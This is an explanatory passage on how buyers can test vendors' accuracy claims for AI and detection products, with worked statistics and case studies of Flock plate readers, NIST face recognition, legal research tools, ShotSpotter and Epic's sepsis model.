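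Accuracy of 93 percent on whole plates and 96 percent on characters are compatible if the errors cluster on a few bad images. Suppose the software reads 100 plates of seven characters each, gets 93 plates entirely right, and misreads four characters on each of the other seven. It has then misread 28 of 700 characters, so 96 percent are correct.

A misread causes a false alert only when the wrong string is on the hotlist, so the false alert rate depends on how many vehicles passed Roseville's cameras. Traffic in the nearby town of Truckee offers a rough guide. The Truckee Police Department's *Truckee CA PD* page lists 25 cameras and 122,997 vehicles detected in 30 days, about 4,900 per camera. According to an undated CBS News report, Roseville has ten plate readers and approval for ten more. Ten cameras with Truckee's traffic would record about 1.2 million vehicles in two years. On that estimate,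 about one vehicle in 1,200 triggered one of the 1,011 false alerts, a specificity of 99.9 percent, and about one in 2,900 triggered a correct alert. Roseville is much bigger than Truckee, so its cameras probably recorded more traffic, which would make both rates lower.

If the software misread a quarter of the plates, it made about 300,000 errors, and one in 300 of them would have had to match a hotlist entry. Whether that is plausible depends on the length of the list. Red Banyan points out that misreads tend to swap similar characters, such as 8 and B, and argues that this makes a match more likely than it would be by chance.

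So the 71 percent does not disprove the 96 percent, but the 96 percent was little use to Roseville. Officers there need to know how often an alert is right and how many wanted cars the software misses, and they can't work out either from the share of characters it reads correctly. They can't work out the number of missed cars from the alerts either. If the software read between 75 and 93 percent of wanted plates correctly, it missed about 30 to 140 wanted cars while catching 416. Techdirt reports that the police were also frustrated by missing records, including at least two cases involving suspects' vehicles.

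Flock blames the installation. Roseville uses older cameras, mounted higher and further from the traffic than the company recommends, and photographs only the backs of vehicles. That may explain many of the misreads, and it also confirms that the optimal conditions did not apply. Flock says performance has since improved significantly, which the police dispute. In April 2025 a supervisor told the company that 16 of the previous week's 17 flagged plates were wrong. That is a higher share than 71 percent, but with only 17 alerts the underlying rate could be anything from about 71 percent to nearly 100. She may also have written because it was an unusually bad week. Her report is therefore weak evidence that the cameras had got worse, though it is hard to reconcile with a large improvement by then.

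The department says no misread led to a stop or an arrest, because its staff must compare the photograph with the hotlist and an officer must then confirm the plate by eye. The false alerts mostly took up dispatchers' time.

Flock also publishes a much more favorable figure. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* quotes its website as saying that only nine out of a million alerts sent to police are flagged as inaccurate, a claim the magazine could not verify. At that rate, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce Roseville's 1,011 misreads. The figure is probably so low because it counts only the errors that police report. A dispatcher who sees from the photograph that the plate is wrong can ignore the alert without flagging it, so the figure may measure how often customers complain.

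Even if cameras read every plate correctly, some alerts would still be false. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) found, by Red Banyan's account, that 161 of 498 alerts were false although the cameras had read the plates correctly. The hotlists were out of date, and some still included stolen cars that the police had already recovered. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People Because License Plate Readers Flagged Their*, the findings contributed to the department's decision to let its Flock contract expire.

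Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* sensibly advises buyers to run a trial and measure how many plates the cameras capture and read correctly, at different speeds and with different types of plate. Roseville's experience suggests also counting right and wrong alerts, with the cameras mounted at the height and angle planned for actual use.

### Comparing two vendors

Suppose one vendor's software reads 85 of 100 X-rays correctly and a rival's reads 90 of a different 100 correctly. This is weak evidence that the rival's product is better, because two equally good products would differ by five or more about one time in three. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference runs from 4 percentage points in the first vendor's favour to 14 in the rival's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 85 and 90 percent accuracy, a buyer would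 need nearly 700 cases for each vendor.

A buyer who gives both vendors the same cases needs fewer trials to compare them. Neither vendor can have had an easier set, and the buyer can ignore every case on which the two products agree. If the products are equally good, each is as likely as the other to win any remaining case, so those results should behave like a series of fair coin tosses.

How much it helps to test both products on the same cases depends on how often their results differ. If the rival gets all of the first vendor's 85 cases right and five more out of 100, it has won all five disagreements. If the products were equally accurate, one or the other would win all five about 6 percent of the time. If the rival instead wins ten disagreements and loses five, the scores are still 90 and 85, but equally accurate products would produce a split at least that uneven 30 percent of the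 time. If the first test were doubled to 200 shared cases and the rival won all ten disagreements, the probability would fall to 0.2 percent. The Louisville school district could have compared its two weapons scanners this way.

Babylon's study had a similar problem with sample size. The chatbot's score of 80 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 71 to 87 percent. That range includes both the doctors' average of 83.9 percent and rates well below it.

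### Repeated and related cases

All these figures assume independent cases, but vendors' test sets often contain related ones. At the extreme, running the 1954 translation program 299 times on the same card would count as one trial.

More often the cases overlap partly. Suppose a vendor tests fracture software on 300 X-rays, ten from each of 30 patients. A patient with brittle bones or a metal plate may cause errors in all ten images. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results for the same patient are unrelated and 1 if the software always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. With *m* images per patient, *n* images provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 X-rays are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a failure rate below roughly 5 percent, rather than the 1 percent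 that 300 independent X-rays would support.

Roseville's alerts include repeats too. Red Banyan mentions one resident whose plate the software misread at least six times. If the 1,427 alerts were independent, the 71 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. Because they aren't, the real margin is wider.

### When the vendor picks the sample

More cases do not help if the vendor has chosen them for being easy. Testing the software on a thousand X-rays of obvious fractures gives a very precise estimate of its performance on obvious fractures only. But a buyer who knows how the vendor selected the cases can sometimes correct for the selection, and may even learn more than from a random sample. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021), an economic theory paper, works out when this is possible. It compares a random sample with one of the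 same size that contains only the highest results from a larger set, and assumes that the person judging the sample knows about the selection.

Suppose a product's score on any batch of X-rays equals its true quality plus normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The vendor runs ten batches and shows only the best score, which is on average 7.7 points too high. But the best of ten scores varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A buyer who knows that there were ten batches can therefore subtract 7.7 and get a better estimate than one random batch would have given. Seeing all ten scores would be better still, because their average has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

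Whether selection helps the buyer depends on the shape of the noise. With normal noise, large positive errors are so rare that the best of ten usually falls in a narrow range. If they are more common, the buyer may be shown a single extreme outlier. With exponentially distributed noise and the same 5-point standard deviation for a single batch, the standard deviation of the best of ten rises to 6.2 points, and selection leaves the buyer worse informed. More generally, when noise adds to quality, selection helps if the logarithm of the noise's reverse hazard rate (its probability density divided by its cumulative probability) is concave and hurts if it is convex.

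Showing only the best of several runs can also make a pass-or-fail demonstration more or less informative. A hand-picked success is decent evidence of a rare ability but very poor evidence of routine reliability. Suppose a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or poor. On a routine task, the good version succeeds 90 percent of the time and the poor one 30 percent. After watching one random run, the buyer can tell which version it is with 80 percent accuracy. After watching the best of ten runs, accuracy drops to 51 percent, barely better than guessing, because both versions almost always have a success to show. On a very hard task, where the good version succeeds 10 percent of the time and the poor one 0.1 percent, watching the best of ten instead of one random run raises accuracy from 55 to 82 percent, because a single run would probably fail with either version.

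This correction works only if the buyer knows how many runs the vendor chose from. If the buyer in the X-ray example allows for ten batches but the vendor ran a hundred, the corrected estimate is still almost 5 points too high. If a vendor simply shows its first batch but the buyer assumes it is the best of ten, the buyer will subtract 7.7 points from a fair score. A vendor that doesn't select its results therefore has good reason to let the buyer choose the cases, or to hand over a complete log of its runs.

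## How can someone other than the vendor repeat the test?

Even a complete log of runs comes from the vendor. An outsider can check the vendor's result by reproducing it (rerunning the test on the same cases) or replicating it (testing the same claim on new cases). Reproducing Babylon's study would require running the same 100 vignettes through the same version of the chatbot. That would reveal a miscount or a lucky run, but a chatbot tuned to those vignettes would pass again. Replication would require new vignettes or, better, real patients. If a result can be reproduced but not replicated, the vendor probably reported it honestly, but the result does not hold for other cases.

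### Who runs the test and who pays

Babylon ran its own test. Evolv paid a university centre to run one, but also wrote the criteria and edited the report. The payment alone would have been less of a problem, because a vendor can pay for a sound test if someone else chooses the cases, scores the results and decides what to publish.

A buyer can also run a test or commission one. The city of Fayetteville, North Carolina, hired Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice to study the first 18 months of its ShotSpotter gunshot detection system. The data included emergency calls, the city's public records and a workbook kept by ShotSpotter, according to *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*. So even an evaluator working for the buyer may depend partly on the vendor's records. Buyers also have biases, since an official who championed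 a purchase may not want to hear that it was a mistake.

A public body can test many vendors' products at once and publish the results. It has less reason to favour any vendor, but it cannot reproduce each buyer's working conditions.

### A blind comparison, step by step

Suppose a group of clinics wants to compare three programs that detect wrist fractures.

The clinics first write down the lowest sensitivity and specificity they will accept, what counts as an error, and how they will score an X-ray for which a program gives no result. If they wait until the results are in, anyone who already prefers one program can look for a measure on which it scores best.

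They then collect X-rays that no vendor has seen, ideally every wrist X-ray from a set period, so that nobody can pick the easy ones. Two radiologists label each image without seeing any program's output, and a third settles disagreements. Careless labelling lowers the scores of good products, since even a perfect program will score only 97 percent if 3 percent of the labels are wrong.

Cases can leak during the test itself. If a program runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every image the clinics submit. Its staff could study the images or add them to the training data, and a second round would then partly test memory. The vendor could also recognise the testers' account and give it a better version. *VLAIR*, a 2025 comparison of legal research tools by the testing company Vals AI, had this weakness. Vals gave no vendor the questions in advance, but it submitted nearly all of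 them through the vendors' own interfaces, at least three times each. Running the software on the buyer's machines avoids the problem. Where that is impossible, the clinics can use an ordinary customer account, hold back a second set of cases for any retest, and forbid the vendor to keep the images.

Next, the clinics freeze the version of each program and record its settings. Otherwise a vendor may update its software halfway through the test, and the final score will combine results from two versions.

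Every program gets the same X-rays, including those that another program failed to read. If a program skips the twenty hardest images and the clinics leave them out of its total, it will look better than a rival that attempted them.

The people scoring the results should not know which program produced which output. A radiologist who expects a famous brand to do well may score its vague reports too generously. Removing names may not be enough, because layout or length can reveal the product. Vals also removed links to sources that only one product could reach, and had at least two evaluators score each answer.

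Finally, the clinics report every run, including crashes and products whose vendors pulled out. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. Withdrawals inflate the published scores. Suppose several products would each answer 75 percent of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a 200-question test. By luck, some will score above 75 percent and some below. If all those below withdraw, the rest will average about 77.4 percent.

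### NIST's face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public test of this kind. According to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, NIST's face recognition programme grew out of a Defense Department counterdrug effort to evaluate government-funded prototypes. Vendors anywhere in the world can now enter voluntarily.

A vendor sends NIST its software as a compiled library, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST's guidance for vendors lists five stages: validation, timing, full evaluation, report writing and publication. For validation, NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on NIST's machines as on the vendor's. The validation images may not resemble those in the real test, so a vendor learns little about the real test from them. NIST then runs the software on images that it keeps to itself, and publishes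 the results under each developer's name.

The NIST (2020) report on one-to-many search, in which software looks for a face in a large database, used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. No police force could easily assemble a test that large. But NIST describes the portraits as "reasonably well-controlled", and a frame from a shop's security camera is usually much worse. NIST also used 3.2 million webcam photos and 200,000 side views, which are harder to match. Even these don't show how a tired officer will treat a list of possible matches, or whether the police will set a sensible threshold for a match.

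The software NIST tests may also differ from the product on sale. NIST's participation agreement calls the submissions "algorithm prototypes", so a buyer has to ask whether the product contains the same algorithm. The agreement lets vendors resubmit without a new application. A vendor that keeps whichever changes raise its score could gradually fit its software to the kind of photos NIST uses without ever seeing them.

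Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many contracts, and some contracts explicitly require one. Requiring an evaluation is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but the buyer still needs to test those products with its own cameras and staff.

### Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

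Legal research tools are harder to test in this way, because they run on the vendors' servers and many legal questions have no single correct answer. The tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. In 2023 and 2024, vendors made strong promises about "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes produce. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, said that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts".

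*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested the promises with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The team, mostly from Stanford University, registered the questions publicly before the test so that it could not choose them based on the results. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It classed an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave correct information without citations.

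To check the scoring, a fourth labeller rescored 48 answers without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them on 85.4 percent of the answers. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.77, which implies that *e* was about 37 percent.

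| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why testers should choose the measure in advance. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. When it did answer completely, it hallucinated about as often as Westlaw's tool.

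Many of the errors involved real cases. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by another judge. The link worked, so in a narrow sense the citation was "hallucination-free". LexisNexis later said that its promise applied to linked citations and was "not perfection". A misdescribed real case may well be more dangerous to a lawyer than an invented one, because looking up the citation will not expose the mistake.

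Magesh and colleagues suggested that Westlaw's tool made more errors partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI made errors in 17 percent of its answers, and Westlaw's tool in 33 percent. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26 percent of its answers would have contained at least one. By this rough estimate, length could explain about half of the gap.

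The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on Thomson Reuters' own guides and templates, instead of Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* objected that the company had not built this product for researching cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters says it provided access in the days before publication, but the researchers say they received it after they first released their results.

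The company had a fair point about Ask Practical Law AI, whose narrow library explains many of its incomplete answers. But the product the company preferred, Westlaw's AI tool, then did worse. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests had found accuracy of about 90 percent. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a third resolved disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had asked kinds of questions that customers rarely ask. That may explain part of the gap, but the tools did best on the false-premise questions, probably the most artificial group, and worse on questions closer to lawyers' real work. The two sets of tests may also have defined accuracy differently. If Thomson Reuters counted incomplete answers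 as accurate, the comparable Stanford figure would be 67 percent, not 42, but the company has not published enough detail to settle this. It supported independent testing in principle, though Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported a call for such studies to be done "in partnership" with the industry.

These error rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the new CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters released that August. It also quotes the researchers as saying that the tools' responses changed during the test, particularly those of Lexis+ AI.

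The Vals comparison of October 2025 is more recent, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing from it. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 percent. ChatGPT and the specialist tools both averaged 80 percent on accuracy, but the specialist tools scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. Vals AI acknowledges that the lawyers may have lost points because their answers were shorter, and that at least one of the vendors is its customer. Its questions and scoring differ from Stanford's, so the 80 percent does not show how much legal research tools have improved.

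Lawyers can use another AI system to look for errors, but many of its warnings may be false. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, caught 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55 percent. These figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were false. The researchers note that checkers without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

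Incomplete databases can distort automated tests too, because a checker that looks up each citation may count a real one as invented if its database lacks it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the database's coverage determines the hallucination rate a test reports. The paper also says the Stanford study found "fabricated citations" in 17 to 33 percent of responses, but that is not what Magesh and colleagues measured.

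Vals has since worked with NextLadder Ventures to test 23 general models on helping people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (November 2026) reports that the models met only 30 to 50 percent of the criteria for directing people to local services. That test does not cover the market leaders' research products either.

### ShotSpotter and the definition of an error

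Police departments across the United States use ShotSpotter, which uses outdoor microphones to detect gunfire. Software picks out sounds that might be shots and estimates where they came from. Employees of the company that runs it, now called SoundThinking, listen to the recordings and decide whether to alert the police. The company has claimed 97 percent accuracy, while city auditors have found that the police confirm a small minority of alerts as gunfire.

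Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter paid for, reported 97.69 percent accuracy for 2019 to 2021, with false alarms at 0.36 percent. An alert counted as wrong only if a police department reported an error and ShotSpotter's review agreed, so an alert counted as correct if officers found nothing and the department reported no error. Edgeworth recalculated the rate from ShotSpotter's records, so the audit was a reproduction and did not test the system on new cases.

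Edgeworth considered whether some departments rarely report errors. Leaving out the tenth of clients that reported least lowered the measured accuracy by less than one percentage point. This shows that a few careless clients did not distort the average, but it would not reveal a problem that affects every client, such as officers seldom being able to prove that a bang was not a gunshot.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) compared alerts with what the police found when they arrived. Of 50,176 alerts over 17 months, 4,556, or 9.1 percent, led to evidence of a gun crime. But the police had recorded an outcome for only 41,830 alerts, and 10.9 percent of those led to such evidence.

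New York's comptroller also counted video, eyewitnesses and emergency calls as confirmation. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the police confirmed 122 of 940 alerts in June 2023 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771 either way. The share of correct alerts could therefore be anywhere from 13 percent, if none of those 771 were gunfire, to 95 percent, if all of them were, and the comptroller's data are not enough to narrow that range. But the 47 unfounded alerts alone make up 5 percent of the total, more than ten times the false alarm rate in Edgeworth's audit, although one month in one city may not be typical.

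SoundThinking (2024) replied that a lack of evidence does not show that nobody fired. Revolvers do not eject their casings, people pick casings up, and witnesses may refuse to talk. It added that 75 to 80 percent of gunfire in New York goes unreported. These are good reasons not to treat every unconfirmed alert as false, but they are not evidence that the alerts are correct. The argument about unreported gunfire can also be circular. Edgeworth cites an estimate that 88 percent of gunfire goes unreported, and that estimate comes from ShotSpotter data.

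SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire because it comes with a recording. The recording is useful evidence, but the company's staff have interpreted it. SoundThinking also sent recordings to New York of unconfirmed incidents that it considered obvious gunfire, but it chose which ones to send.

New York's contract used another definition and required a score of at least 90 percent. The score was the number of alerts divided by the sum of alerts and known missed shootings. False alarms count as alerts, so they can raise this score but not lower it. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed 30 known shootings, for a score of 78 percent. With 165 more false alarms and the same 30 missed shootings, it would have scored 270 out of 300, or 90 percent.

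Under the contract, a shooting counted as missed only if police learned about it in another way. If three quarters of gunfire goes unreported, as the company says, the 30 known misses might represent about 120 in total. ShotSpotter would then have detected less than half of the gunfire in Manhattan that month, even if all 105 alerts were real. This estimate is rough, since people may be more likely to report shots that hit someone.

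SoundThinking also objected that the audit ignored how quickly ShotSpotter gets help to victims. The auditors did compare response times, and found that police reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. A city might think the faster response is worth the money, but it would still want to know how often the alerts send officers to something other than gunfire, such as fireworks.

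The lack of controlled testing is a central complaint in *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article. A city could safely fire shots and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, without warning the company, and count the alerts. It could also mix recordings of these test sounds with recordings from a random sample of real alerts and ask independent experts to classify them all without knowing which were tests. The experts' errors on the test sounds would show how far to trust their judgement on the rest.

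### Contract terms that keep results private

Some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results, or allow it only with the vendor's consent. A buyer who tests a product carefully and rejects it then can't warn the next buyer, who has to repeat the work. A consent clause may be more misleading than a complete ban, because the vendor can approve favourable results and block the others.

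Vendors can get much the same effect by refusing access, as Thomson Reuters did at first, or by reserving the right to withdraw, as in the Vals comparison. Magesh and colleagues say legal AI systems have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields.

Vendors can reasonably worry that a published test will help attackers, as Evolv does, or that the tester used the wrong settings. A contract can address both concerns without giving the vendor a veto. It could give the vendor a month to point out mistakes and write a reply. It could also let the buyer publish overall results and share sensitive details with other buyers in confidence. The buyer should settle these terms before the test, because a vendor that knows it did badly has little reason to agree to them.

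### Checking that the delivered version is the tested one

A good test result is little use if the vendor delivers a different product from the one tested. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the buyer can check for this by copying NIST's validation step, which is to save the outputs from the test, run the same cases on the delivered product and look for any difference.

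Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so a single difference doesn't show that the delivered version differs from the tested one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as a statistical comparison of two samples. The buyer sends the same prompts many times to both versions and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The buyer then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets at random, measuring the difference each time. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the original one, the two versions probably behave differently.

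Suppose the tested version describes a particular X-ray as fractured in 70 of 100 attempts, and the delivered version does so in 50. If the two systems were identical, a difference that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The buyer should investigate, though the test does not show whether the new version is worse. The cause might be an improvement, a changed setting or a cheaper model.

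Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. Gao and colleagues released a million responses from five models, including quantized versions and versions served by outside companies, so that others can develop better tests.

Researchers have since applied the method to "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined it with fingerprinting, which tries to identify a model from its responses. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a reseller supplies the right model, because the test covers only the prompts used. A reseller could recognise those prompts and send them to the genuine model.

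A buyer can check for changes to the system with a set of prompts, but it needs to keep them secret and mix them with ordinary work. It also needs a trustworthy sample of the tested version's outputs, collected during the test because the vendor may later withdraw that version. The contract can require notice of every update, but the buyer should also run the check at unannounced times in case the vendor makes a change without giving notice.

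## How can a hospital test a product on its own patients?

Hospitals are better placed than most buyers to test an AI product, because they already hold records of thousands of patients and their outcomes. Measuring a product's performance on the buyer's own data is called local validation. In one of the best-documented cases in the United States, hundreds of hospitals had adopted sepsis-prediction software before independent researchers published a test of it.

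### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which includes a sepsis model in its software. The original version is a formula that weighs facts from the patient's record, including whether doctors have ordered antibiotics, and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital decides how high the score must be to set off an alert.

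Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18 percent). Only 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12 percent. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 percent of the total.

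Most of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged were already getting prompt treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60 percent of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 whom both the model and the clinicians missed. The model therefore caught about 21 percent of the patients whose treatment was late. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, wrote that it had identified only 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians missed, but that figure is too low because it is 183 as a share of all 2,552 sepsis cases, including those that clinicians treated on time.

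### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic said that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold. It argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, that customers can see the full formula, and that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

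A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67 percent of cases. Changing the threshold would not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on it. Michigan's hospital operations committee chose the threshold of 6 for its own alerts, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed as sepsis cases, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team counted patients who met federal surveillance criteria, or who had diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that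 Epic had in effect built its model to find cases when clinicians spotted them, even though clinicians miss some cases. He did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use. That seems fair, because Epic's figure may have been accurate under its own definition, but a hospital buys a sepsis alert to find the patients its doctors have not yet recognised.

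### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

In a second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model depended on doctors' own suspicions. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9 percent of them with sepsis, and counted fewer of its predictions each time. For the strictest test, they kept only the predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that somebody already suspects sepsis.

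| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model does no better than chance. A hospital that picked patients at random would also find sepsis in about 5 percent of them.

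Researchers call this problem label leakage. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders enter the record, and the model's score goes up. The alert is then correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria, so even the middle row counts some of the doctors' work as the model's. Part of the drop in the last row may instead occur because the record contains less information early in a stay, though that is when a warning would be useful.

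A vendor could truthfully quote the 0.87, so a buyer needs to ask which patients and which predictions an accuracy figure includes.

The original model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

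### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of a single formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases in each one.

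| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

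This time the independent results supported the vendor's claim. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own validation, and the independent results ranged from just below that to well above it. The new version beat the old one at all four systems. When Wong and colleagues counted only the predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

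The last row of the table weakens the result somewhat. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, without a blood count, had no usable score, so the researchers left them out. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. If the model catches 60 percent of the rest, it catches about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there. A hospital with a faster laboratory would have fewer patients without a usable score.

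The model also still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops in the next 12 hours. Over a whole hospital stay, the figure is four to eight, which might be acceptable if an alert only adds the patient to a watchlist.

### Testing on past records

The quickest way for a hospital to check a product is to run it on the records of past patients and compare its output with what happened to them. This retrospective test puts no patient at risk and can cover tens of thousands of stays. It can expose a poor AUC, an unsuitable threshold, or a group of patients for whom the product works badly.

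But a product can look more accurate on past records than it would be in live use. A laboratory result may be recorded under the time when a nurse drew the blood, not the time when the result arrived, so the test gives the software the result hours before it was available. Staff may also have corrected errors that would still have been in the record when the software used it. And if the vendor has tuned the product on the hospital's records, the hospital has to test it on different ones. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained Epic's second version on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

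A hospital can test a product using only the product's scores and the patients' outcomes, without the vendor's code. The editorial that accompanied the first Michigan study warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to local testing, according to Fierce Healthcare. The second version is more complex than the first, but several hospital groups have tested it this way.

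### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients' data, but staff do not see its output. This reveals problems that a test on cleaned-up past records would miss, such as a broken data feed or a score that arrives late. It also shows how many alerts a ward would receive on a normal day.

Mass General Brigham ran such a trial from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters at the group's nine hospitals. At a threshold of 9, which gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82 percent of sepsis cases and flagged 21 percent of all encounters. About one in nine flagged encounters involved sepsis. The median warning came 3.4 hours before onset.

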